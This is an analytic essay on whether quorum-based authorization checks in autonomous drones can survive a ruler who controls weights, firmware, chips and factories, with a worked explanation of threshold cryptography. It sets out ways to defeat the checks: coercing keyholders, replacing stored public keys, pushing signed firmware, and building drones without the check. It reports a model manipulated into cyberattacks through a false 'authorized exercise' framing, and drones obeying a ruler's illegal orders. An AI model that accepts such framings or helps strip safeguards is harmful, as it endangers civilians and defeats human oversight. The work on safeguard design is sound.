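# Whether authorization requirements in autonomous weapons can survive a ruler's control of weights and hardware

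## What a built-in approval requirement is, and what a ruler must control to defeat it

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator once someone has activated it. An authorization check is a mechanism in such a weapon that blocks the use of force until someone approves it. The strictest version requires approval from several independent parties, so that no general, minister or president can send an automated force into action alone. These parties are called keyholders because each would usually approve by using a secret cryptographic key. The quorum is the smallest number of keyholders who must agree.

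Suppose a state has 10,000 armed drones and five keyholders: the head of state, the chief of the armed forces, a senior judge and two legislators from rival parties. The drones can find and attack targets by themselves, but none can release a weapon until three of the five keyholders have approved the operation. Cryptographers know how to make those approvals practically impossible to forge. The ruler, meaning the person or small group in command of the state, elected or not, is a harder problem. A ruler who controls the laboratory that trains the drones' software, the factory that builds the drones and the depot that repairs them may not need to forge approvals.

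### Why anyone wants a check

Human armies already contain a veto of sorts, although nobody designed it as one. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes an army as a hierarchy in which each level breaks an order into smaller orders for the level below. The hierarchy depends on obedience, but it leaves a narrow margin for judgment. A unit can question an order that does not fit what it sees on the ground, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse a "manifestly unlawful" one. This margin rarely matters, but when the person at the top has gone wrong, it stops the error from reaching every soldier below.

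A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines that carry out every valid order no longer depends on soldiers' willingness to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, published by the research organization Forethought, argues that even dictators need other people to fight, administer and work for them, and that this need spreads power through a society. AI systems loyal to one person would remove that need. In one of the study's scenarios, officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival state is rising. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and there is great pressure to deploy quickly. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order, even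 if nobody was planning a coup when they were bought.

The three authors recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Requiring several senior officials to approve its use is perhaps the most direct way to build the limit on individual control into a machine. The authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many such protections while seizing power, but they think no one person could remove some of them, such as technically enforced terms of service. The main dispute is whether a leader could remove a check built into a weapon.

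Automation could remove thousands of people who might refuse an order to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in July 2026, counts three to six people behind a single small attack drone in Ukraine: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, a payload engineer, and a commander who decides whether to strike. At that rate, 10,000 drones in the air at once would need 30,000 to 60,000 people. Crews fly one mission after another, so a real force would need fewer, but still thousands, and a plotter cannot know in advance which of them will refuse. Full automation would cut the number to one, and requiring approval from three keyholders would raise it only to three, whose names the plotter would know. A built-in check is therefore a weak substitute for soldiers who might refuse, and nearly all its value depends on how independent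 the keyholders are.

Bondar and Mande judged that no one had yet fielded a drone able to handle a whole mission alone, though Russia was closest. But drones do not always wait for a person before they kill. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) recounts in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, probably the first deaths of this kind. The Pentagon also plans to consolidate command of its scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, with a first operating capability by October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The stated reasons are speed, scale and cost, which fits Torges's expectation that concentrated control will emerge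 as armies seek more capability for less money, without anyone wanting it for its own sake.

### Which safeguards a commander will accept

States have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, where a few people control overwhelming force. Torges draws on that experience to identify three types of safeguard for military AI.

Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. In the example, every drone would verify a cryptographic signature before acting, so that a foreign hacker could not direct it. Containment limits how much of the force any one compromised point can reach. The state might split the 10,000 drones into ten equal groups with separate control systems and different software, so that a single break-in would capture at most a thousand. Soundness of command is a check on the order itself, even when the order is genuine and comes from the very top. The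 three-of-five rule is a check of this kind. Such checks can require a second party to agree, or allow refusal further down on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders have good reason to want integrity of command and containment, which keep their forces from being turned against them. Soundness of command constrains the commander, who usually has to agree before anyone can install it. Torges therefore expects resistance to it, and the incentive he describes is hard to dispute. For the same reason, a military that wants secure command links may not want a quorum, even though engineers may use the same cryptography to build both.

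The distinction is less clear for containment than his account suggests. Dividing drones into ten separate groups that all answer to one president protects the president from hackers, but it doesn't protect anyone else from the president. If the groups answered to authorities whom the president could not dismiss, the division would also limit the president, and would presumably meet the same resistance as a quorum.

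### Where in the weapon a check can sit

In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist 2026) summarizes the New York Times's reporting on the wreckage. Ukrainian investigators and experts found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer used in robots, and concluded that an onboard AI system had guided the drone. Its operators had programmed it to fly toward the area, and the software reportedly chose the target. A drone like this has six parts that matter for an authorization check.

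The drone's sensors, such as cameras and a satellite-navigation receiver, supply the data that its other parts use. Sensors cannot enforce a quorum, but the drone needs its position and the time to apply an approval that covers one district until midnight. Someone who can falsify those inputs can make the drone accept an approval for a border zone while it is over the capital.

The chip that runs the software has a root of trust, a part that the manufacturer fixes permanently and on which all the chip's later security checks depend. An approval check at this level could be a circuit that blocks the firing signal until the chip has verified three approvals. To remove this check, an attacker must replace or alter the chip despite any anti-tamper protection the designers have added, meaning physical measures that resist, reveal or respond to such attempts.

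Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls what else may run on it. Engineers could write firmware that loads the targeting software only after a quorum has approved. But all firmware needs updates, and a well-designed chip accepts only updates signed with the signing key. One person with that key could send all 10,000 drones a version that doesn't require approval.

An AI model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior. A developer can train the model to hold fire unless it has received approval, but this training is a poor choice as the only check. Burak Oktenli, writing in 2026 for the Modern War Institute at West Point, cites a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers persuaded a capable model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise, and it then did most of the work of breaking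 into roughly thirty organizations. A check that exists only inside the model can fail if the model misjudges the situation, and it disappears if somebody retrains the model or loads another. The developer can add a stronger check by encrypting the weights under a threshold key, a cryptographic key split so that only a quorum can use it.

A ruler can defeat the approval requirement by replacing the keys, which are easy to overlook. Each keyholder has a secret key, and each drone stores the matching public keys, which it uses to test whether an approval is genuine. Suppose a technician replaces the five stored public keys with new ones whose secret keys the ruler holds. The drone still requires three valid approvals out of five, and the code that checks them still works, but the ruler can now supply all three.

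The last component is the radio link, which carries orders and approvals to the drone. Bondar and Mande regard dependence on this link as the critical weakness of present drones, because jamming, distance or terrain can cut it. Designers can have the quorum approve a mission before takeoff, but then they must trust the drone for as long as the approval lasts. They can also require approval in flight, but then an enemy can disarm the force by jamming the link. Commanders will ask for a fallback for when the link is jammed, and a ruler can use the same fallback when there is no jamming.

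A state could install the quorum rule on each drone or in the software that directs them. Bondar and Mande separate autonomy on the individual platform from the orchestration software that assigns targets and tasks to hundreds or thousands of platforms. Installing the rule once in the orchestration software, instead of on 10,000 drones, would be cheaper and make it easier to inspect. But an attacker would then have to replace only that software, and anyone able to send commands directly to the drones could bypass the rule.

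Oktenli's own design puts the check outside the model, at the point of action, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI system does not control. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a set time and abort if no authorization came. This is a good description of how an authorization check should work, but he wrote it to keep an enemy from manipulating a commander's weapons. In Torges's terms, it mostly serves integrity of command. Oktenli does not extend it to the commander's own head of state.

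An approval requirement is an enforcing check if the weapon cannot work without it, and a software rule if somebody can switch it off while the weapon goes on working. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that a single loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, may shift between human-authorized and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. Human approval in such a munition is a setting. One way to test a check is to delete it and see whether the drone still attacks. The result depends on who does the deleting, so a claim that a check is unbreakable needs to specify who is trying to break it. For example, a check in signed firmware is an enforcing check against a lieutenant who lacks the signing key, but only a software rule for the office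 that holds it.

### Who would try to defeat it, and how

A rogue officer controls some drones, perhaps a whole base, and has valid credentials for ordinary orders, but cannot sign new firmware or order new chips and must act before superiors notice. A commander acting within existing systems has lawful authority over all 10,000 drones and the people who maintain them. The commander can dismiss subordinates and invoke emergency procedures, but must use the drones, contractors and signing keys that already exist. A ruler who also owns the factories and laboratories can change all of these.

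Real heads of state may fall between the last two positions. An American president commands the armed forces, while private firms train the leading AI models and make the chips. The distance between the two positions can shrink. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Bondar and Mande argue, on grounds of military effectiveness, that the armed forces should own the orchestration software so that decisions by a company's chief executive cannot disrupt it. That would also remove one of the outsiders whose cooperation a president now needs.

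Any of these opponents has three ways to defeat the check. One is to threaten, bribe or replace the keyholders. Who the five keyholders are matters more than how many there are. Suppose each has an independent one-in-five chance of giving way under pressure. An outsider who starts with no keys has about a 6 percent chance of getting three or more. The head of state in the example starts with one key and commands the general who holds another, so he or she needs only one more, and the chance that at least one of the other three keyholders gives way is about 49 percent. If the defense minister replaced one of the legislators, the ruler might have a quorum from the start. The outsider's 6 percent is also too low, because arresting one keyholder frightens the rest, so their chances of giving way aren't independent.

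Another way to defeat the requirement is to remove the check from existing weapons by changing their firmware, stored keys or chips. The time and number of people this takes depend heavily on where the check sits. If a signed update can remove it, a few people can unlock the whole force in the time it takes to transmit the file. If technicians must open every drone and spend, say, two hours on it, a hundred of them would need five 40-hour weeks to convert 10,000 drones. A government could spare that time, but five weeks is long to keep the work secret, and the ruler would again depend on a hundred people who might refuse or talk.

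The remaining way is to leave the old drones locked and build new ones without the check. This is the omission argument, and it may be the most serious threat when a ruler has factories, because no lock in the existing drones can prevent it.

| | Coerce keyholders | Remove the check from existing drones | Build drones without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue officer | Hard to reach three of them | Only drones within reach, and only where the check is a software rule | No |
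| Commander within existing systems | Possible, through threats or dismissal | Possible if maintainers or the holders of signing keys comply | Only with suppliers' help |
| Ruler with factories and laboratories | Possible | Possible; tamper protection may add time and cost | Possible; takes time and may need foreign parts |

Most designs for secure weapons aim at the top row of this table. The dispute over built-in approval concerns the bottom one.

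### What American policy requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. It does not require a person to approve each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 version by the think tank CSIS, stressed that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version does not contain that phrase either, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention. A Defense Department official nevertheless told NOTUS in 2026, for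 *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The official added that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

The directive requires several officials to approve some types of autonomous weapon, but this is not a quorum for using them. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, three officials must agree again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Once they had approved the drone in the example, a commander could use all 10,000 without another signature from any of them. The president appoints all four officials.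 Some weapons need no such review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases against incoming missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon must then notify Congress, but a statute in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, gives it 30 days after the waiver to do so.

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, and the 2023 text is still the latest public version. One stated aim of the update is AI that will "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which in Torges's terms is integrity of command. A defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the existing review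 process into law and, according to Liang, would also require means for operators to intervene and take manual control. Neither the memorandum nor the provisions Liang describes would require several independent approvers for the use of force.

Two technical requirements in the directive bear on whether a later government could add such a rule and keep it. Designers must include anti-tamper mechanisms suited to the danger of "unauthorized parties" interfering with the weapon, but a head of state who orders a change through the chain of command is unlikely to count as one. Before fielding, officials must also verify that technicians can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This is sensible for any machine that might attack the wrong target, but it gives the military a fast, tested and lawful procedure for changing the weapon's software, and the same procedure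 can remove any authorization check in that software.

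## The case that the next weapon can be built without the check

A ruler who cannot unlock the existing drones can order 10,000 new ones without the check. This omission argument has four premises:

1. An authorization check binds only the weapons that contain it.
2. The ruler decides what the state builds or buys next.
3. A weapon without the check works at least as well as one with it.
4. The ruler can get enough of these weapons before anyone stops the project.

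If all four hold, a check can delay a ruler who wants sole command of an automated force, but cannot prevent it.

### The argument at its strongest

Someone can accept that the authorization check is unbreakable and still argue that a ruler could build the next weapon without it. Better cryptography and tougher chips don't answer this argument, because they only protect the check in weapons that have one.

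The claim that an unlocked weapon works at least as well as a locked one is easy to defend. An authorization check only stops a weapon from firing. Leaving it out doesn't reduce range, accuracy or speed, and it removes several ways to fail, such as a jammed link or an unreachable keyholder. An honest general might prefer the unlocked version for these reasons alone. Torges adds that competition between states also favors leaving the check out, because once a rival has automated its forces, matching it can become "a forced move". A ruler could therefore say, perhaps truthfully, that the drone is unlocked to withstand enemy jamming.

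The standard of "at least as well" suits a war against another state, but a ruler planning to seize power needs less. Clumsier drones could arrest a parliament or fire on a crowd, and a few hundred might be enough. Making unlocked weapons somewhat worse therefore answers the argument only if they also become too poor to use for seizing power.

A ruler's control over what the state builds varies by country. In the United States, the president appoints the officials who approve new autonomous weapons, but Congress controls the money. If commanders resist checks on themselves, as Torges expects, even the first generation of weapons may be built without one.

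### Which premise each reply attacks

Anyone who thinks a built-in check can constrain a ruler has to reject at least one of the premises, and the main proposals depend on rejecting different ones.

Advocates of chip controls can argue that the ruler's next drone will also contain the check if a single factory makes the only chips good enough for an autonomous drone and puts the check in every one. This works only if the ruler doesn't control the factory and can't replace it.

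One reply to the claim that a weapon works as well without the check is that the model's weights can be encrypted under a threshold key. The ruler's engineers can build a new drone and leave out the approval code, but without a quorum they cannot decrypt the model that recognizes targets. They have to use another model, so the reply is weaker if they can train, copy or download a good one.

Other proposals would divide control of weights, signing keys and chips among bodies that the ruler cannot dismiss, so that the ruler no longer decides alone what the state builds. A more modest reply is that the ruler will eventually get unlocked weapons, but that the work takes long enough, and is visible enough, for courts, legislators or officers to act first.

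Both technical replies depend on a political fact, that someone other than the ruler controls a part the next weapon cannot do without. A check in every chip helps only if someone outside the ruler's control runs the factory. Encrypted weights help only if no unencrypted copy survives in a laboratory that the ruler owns, and the laboratory that trained the model once had one. In a state where the ruler decides everything that gets built, both replies fail, leaving only the delay.

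### Why software makes omission cheaper

A state leaving a mechanical safety device out of a missile had to change the drawings, perhaps the tooling, and then every missile on the production line. In an autonomous drone, the authorization check may be a small part of a large program. Programmers can remove it once, and the factory can copy the edited program onto every new drone without changing the airframe, motors or explosives. A check built into the chip as a circuit is harder to omit, because the ruler needs a different chip.

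The difficulty also depends on whether the ruler has the source code, the human-readable text of the program. If so, deleting a check is routine work for a few programmers. But a contractor may refuse to hand over the source code. The ruler then needs someone to rewrite the program, which until recently was slow and risky enough to be a barrier. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting code from scratch "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make".

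This advice is out of date. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how companies now use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, to rewrite software. GitHub, which hosts software projects, moved the program that runs its Copilot coding agent into another programming language in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines. One engineer, Stephen Toub, directed most of the work, with a team supporting him. He said it took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of his own time, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The makers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days with dozens of agents working in parallel.

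Needing fewer people matters more than the savings, which mean little to a state that could always have paid a team for two years. A ruler who wanted software for an illegal force used to need a team of programmers willing to write it, and any of them could refuse or talk. The GitHub figures suggest that one willing engineer and a few helpers might now be enough.

Agents are good at rewriting software because the old program serves as a specification, and they can run both versions and compare the results. They can do this even when they have only the finished program and can't get its source code. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, published in October 2026, explains the method used to rebuild a series of video games. The agent writes source code, compiles it, and checks whether the output matches the original file byte for byte. Because each attempt either passes or fails, agents can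 work for hours without anyone grading the results.

Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, recounts spending three months rebuilding a popular shooting game this way, with help from several other enthusiasts. TechSpot reports that the project used 17 agents. *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, from Tom's Hardware, identifies the game as 2009's *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83 percent of the rebuilt functions match the original exactly. AI deserves only part of the credit for the wider trend. TechSpot notes that many of the projects in the news rest on five or six years of work by volunteers, with agents largely completing the final part.

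None of these programs was weapon firmware, and the results may not carry over to it. Heumann had the game's files on an ordinary computer. A careful designer would encrypt a drone's firmware and block attempts to read it from the chip, so engineers without a copy would have to defeat that protection before any agent could start work.

A faithful reconstruction would also reproduce the authorization check. Once engineers delete it, their program no longer matches the original, so they can't automatically test the part they changed by comparing the two. They would have to test the new version in simulation and in flight. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss the hidden behavior of old systems. In a game, such an error might cause a glitch, but it might make a drone crash or attack its own side.

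A rebuilt program also lacks the signing key, without which the old drones will not run the new firmware. It lacks the targeting model too, because the ability to recognize a vehicle is in the weights, not the source code around them. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports only the claim that a ruler can easily replace the ordinary code in a weapon, including code that requires approvals. It provides little information about how hard the model or the chip would be to replace.

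### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The closest real case began when Anthropic refused to let the American military use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous killing. The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It prohibited the first because it considered current models too unreliable to make lethal decisions by themselves, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*.

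In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26. Amodei said the department had the right to choose its contractors and offered to help it switch smoothly to another supplier.

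Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although the Pentagon could have just bought from someone else. The label lets the government exclude a company because its products might expose military systems to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He issued separate designations under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeals court brief, and a different court reviewed each.

Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, heard the case on the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The case also covered President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company. Lin suspended the designation in March and ruled against the government on all three measures on August 27. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), she found that the government had retaliated against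 Anthropic for protected speech, denied it due process, and stretched a statute aimed at sabotage and malicious modification to cover a company that openly insisted on contract terms. But her order left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and move to another provider.

The other designation rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the challenge to it went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one, so the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its information systems, including any use by contractors there. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because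 Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

Both rulings may still change. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight Lin's decision. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the other case, and the petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the petition, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The result makes little difference to the omission argument, because even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy a model with Anthropic's restrictions.

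By then the Pentagon had other suppliers. On May 1, about nine weeks after Anthropic's refusal, it announced agreements to use AI from seven companies on its classified networks, and it added an eighth within hours (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The eight are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. The department described the purpose as "lawful operational use", according to the German broadcaster DW. It is less clear what each company gave up. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in a July letter to the Pentagon that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails", so some of the eight may have kept conditions that the public cannot see.

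The case is good evidence that a state can get around one supplier's refusal. A condition of this kind holds only if every capable supplier insists on it. If nine suppliers each had a 90 percent chance of refusing and decided independently, all nine would refuse only about 39 percent of the time. But they would not decide independently, because Anthropic's competitors will have noticed the billions of dollars in lost business that it says the designation has cost it.

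It is much weaker evidence about locks. According to Popular AI's account of Lin's opinion, the two restrictions were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically after delivering the model, and could not directly see how the Pentagon used it. The company was not a keyholder either, since no strike needed its approval. The appeals court did mention something closer to a check. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also builds restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. But those restrictions no longer apply once a customer switches to another model.

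The case also does not show whether an unrestricted weapon works as well as a restricted one. The Pentagon said the eight agreements were meant to combine data, improve situational awareness and support people's decisions. These are uses of office and command software, so the agreements do not show that any of the companies' models would make a good targeting system for a drone.

The majority's reasoning could cause more trouble for real locks than it did for contract terms. If a model that might refuse a task counts as a security risk, the government could argue more forcefully that a drone is one if outsiders can keep it from firing. Lin's reading of the other statute might protect a supplier that disclosed such a lock, but it would not make the Pentagon buy the drone.

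### Time, people and secrecy

The omission argument is weakest on timing. The Pentagon was replacing software openly, with willing suppliers, and its chief information officer still allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. During that period, as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records, Anthropic objected that the department required it to keep supplying Claude while forbidding contractors to use it. To build new drones, the ruler needs airframes, chips, explosives and test flights besides new software, and the chips must be different ones if the check was in the old chip.

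The delay depends on how many unlocked drones the ruler needs. A factory that makes 200 a week would need 50 weeks to replace all 10,000 locked drones, but only two and a half to make the first 500. Five hundred would probably not defeat an army of human soldiers who opposed the ruler. But they might be enough in a country that had already replaced most of its soldiers with locked drones, because few people would have the means to resist. A state that automates its army because it trusts the check therefore makes drones built without the check more dangerous.

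Agents reduce the number of programmers needed, but people still have to assemble the drones, arm them and fly the tests. Some of them would notice that the new model never requires approval. A ruler with no respectable reason for the change has to keep them quiet, and the project becomes riskier the longer it runs and the more people it involves.

A ruler with a respectable reason to remove the check can do so openly. If jamming has made the quorum impractical, the government can order unlocked drones through the ordinary budget and wait for the old ones to wear out. If it replaced 2,000 drones a year in a force of 10,000, half the force would be unlocked after two and a half years without anyone modifying an old drone. In a war that destroyed 2,000 a month, this would take two and a half months. War would also weaken opposition to the change. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend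 the designation of Anthropic, citing its reluctance to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

Until enough new drones arrive, the old ones stay locked, and the ruler cannot use them to protect the project or arrest the people who object to it. The opposition probably could not use them either. The judge and the two legislators make a quorum without the head of state or the chief of the armed forces, but a quorum can only approve the use of force. Someone else has to launch the drones, and the officers who run the bases answer to the chief of the armed forces.

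## The case for locking the model behind keys held by several parties

A ruler with a few willing engineers can rewrite a drone's ordinary code, but no programmer can write the weights of its targeting model by hand. The most ambitious technical proposal is therefore to store the weights on the drone encrypted under a threshold key, so that only a quorum of keyholders can release them.

Locking the targeting model behind keys held by several parties enforces the approval requirement, at least until a quorum unlocks the drone. Unlike a check on signed orders, the lock also hampers a ruler who builds new drones, because those drones need a targeting model too.

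*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published design. A second processor, sealed in the same tamper-resistant enclosure as the AI chip, would encrypt a model's weights before they left the device, possibly so that only certain other sealed devices could decrypt them. A group as large as "a quorum of states" could set the rules that the processor enforces. The design is for states that want proof that their rivals are keeping a promise. Using it to constrain the head of the state that owns the chips is harder, because that ruler also employs the engineers and runs the factory.

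### Splitting a key among five people

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook exercise in which eleven scientists want to lock up their papers so that the cabinet opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial instead of padlocks.

His method relies on the fact from school geometry that three points determine a parabola. A dealer hides the secret as the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and gives each of the five keyholders one point on the curve. Any three keyholders can combine their points to work out the curve and find the secret, but two cannot, because infinitely many parabolas pass through two points.

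On ordinary graph paper, two points might still give away something about the secret, such as its rough size. Shamir's scheme avoids this by keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number. Modulo 17, for example, 19 becomes 2. Suppose the secret is 5 and the dealer picks the other two coefficients, 3 and 2, at random:

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

| Keyholder | x | 5 + 3x + 2x² | Share (modulo 17) |
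|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Chief of the armed forces | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Judge | 3 | 32 | 15 |
| First legislator | 4 | 49 | 15 |
| Second legislator | 5 | 70 | 2 |

The positions x are public and only the shares are secret. To recover the secret, three keyholders multiply each share by a number that depends only on who is present, and add the results. For the keyholder at x = 1, working with those at 2 and 3, the multiplier is (2 × 3) / ((2 − 1) × (3 − 1)) = 3. The same rule gives −3 for x = 2 and 1 for x = 3. The first three keyholders therefore calculate

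3·10 − 3·2 + 1·15 = 39

and 39 is 5 modulo 17.

Suppose that the head of state and the chief of the armed forces try to recover the secret without the judge. They know that the secret is 3·10 − 3·2 plus the judge's share, which is 7 plus the judge's share modulo 17. If that share is 0, the secret is 7. If it is 1, the secret is 8, and so on through all 17 possibilities. Each possible secret matches exactly one possible share, and because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, all 17 are equally likely. However fast their computers are, the two of them know no more about the secret than someone with no shares. A real key might have 2²⁵⁶ possible values instead of 17, so guessing it is hopeless.

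The state also has to choose the size of the quorum. Shamir observed that the right numbers let any large enough majority act and any large enough minority block it. If three of five keyholders must agree, it takes three refusals to block a release, and the drones remain usable if two shares are lost. If four of five must agree, two people can block a release, but an enemy who killed two keyholders and destroyed their shares would lock the state's drones permanently. Generals will reasonably ask for a spare copy of the whole key in case that happens, but whoever keeps it could unlock the model alone.

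The number of shares required can also mislead. In one of Shamir's examples, a company needs three shares to sign a check, and its president holds three, so the president can sign alone. A state could give its ruler the same power and still truthfully say that its system requires three shares.

### Using the key without ever assembling it

In Shamir's basic scheme, the whole secret is in one place twice, first when the dealer divides it and again when a machine combines the shares. In his check-signing example, a device builds a temporary copy of the signing key from three executives' cards and then destroys it. Shamir noted that this device contains no secrets, so it needs no protection against inspection. But it would need protection against alteration, because if the ruler's technicians maintain it, they can make it keep the copy.

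Joint key generation removes the need for a dealer. Each of the five keyholders draws a random parabola, which crosses the vertical axis at a secret number, and sends every other keyholder one point on it. Each keyholder then adds the points they received to their own. The five parabolas sum to another parabola, which crosses the axis at the sum of the five secret numbers. If those numbers were 4, 11, 6, 16 and 2, the sum would be 39, which is again 5 modulo 17, but no keyholder would know it. The keyholders also publish data that lets the others detect anyone who sends inconsistent points.

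Threshold decryption removes the combining machine's knowledge of the key. In one common kind of encryption, reading a message means taking a number A from the encrypted message and raising it to the power of the secret key. The keyholders do not need to assemble the key for this. Each raises A to the power of his or her own share and sends only the result. Whoever receives the three results combines them with the multipliers from before, now as exponents:

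(A¹⁰)³ × (A²)⁻³ × (A¹⁵)¹ = A³⁹ = A⁵

The last step works if A is a number whose powers repeat every 17 steps, such as 64 modulo 103. The three keyholders would send 100, 79 and 30, which combine to give 93, or 64⁵. At this size anyone could work out the shares from the results. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do so on an ordinary computer, so the keyholders can decrypt one message without revealing the key that opens all the others. ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, describes such schemes as working "without ever reconstructing the keys".

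A targeting model is too large to encrypt this way directly. The state would encrypt it with a fast conventional cipher such as AES, which uses one short key, and then encrypt that key so that only the quorum can recover it. The keyholders' computers could send their three results in a form that only the chip in a particular drone can read, so that the key is recovered only inside that chip.

The same mathematics lets three keyholders sign an order together. Their threshold signature looks exactly like a normal one. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), the American standards institute's invitation to submit designs, requires this interchangeability. The drone then needs to store only one public key, which nobody has to update when a keyholder changes. But the drone cannot distinguish three keyholders from one person who has the whole key. It could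 if it stored five public keys and counted signatures, but then 10,000 drones would need an update each time a keyholder changed. A legislature that distrusts the president might still prefer to count signatures, as long as the president alone cannot issue the updates.

Keyholders will change, because judges retire and legislators lose elections. To replace the shares without changing the key, the keyholders add a random parabola that equals zero at x = 0. Adding 4x + x² to the example turns the shares into 15, 14, 2, 13 and 13. The first three still give the key, since 3·15 − 3·14 + 2 = 5. If a retired chief of the armed forces combines the old share of 2 with the new shares of the head of state and the judge, the result is 3·15 − 3·2 + 2 = 41, which reduces to 7 rather than 5.

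Old shares still work with one another, though, because the key has not changed, so three former keyholders who kept shares from the same period can open the lock. Shamir wrote that a share is gone only when its holder makes it inaccessible "even to himself", and nobody can check that a retired general has done so. Issuing a replacement share also takes three current keyholders. A president who dismisses the judge therefore can't give a share to a friendlier one alone, and the law would have to specify what happens if the other keyholders refuse to admit the successor.

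Brandão and Peralta require submissions to prove security against participants who break the protocol's rules, and to argue for it against an attacker who picks new victims while the protocol is running. Submissions must also discuss recovery from an attacker who moves from one participant to the next over time, as a ruler with a long term in office could. But the key stays secret only while the attacker controls fewer people than the quorum, and cryptography can't prevent keyholders from giving in to threats.

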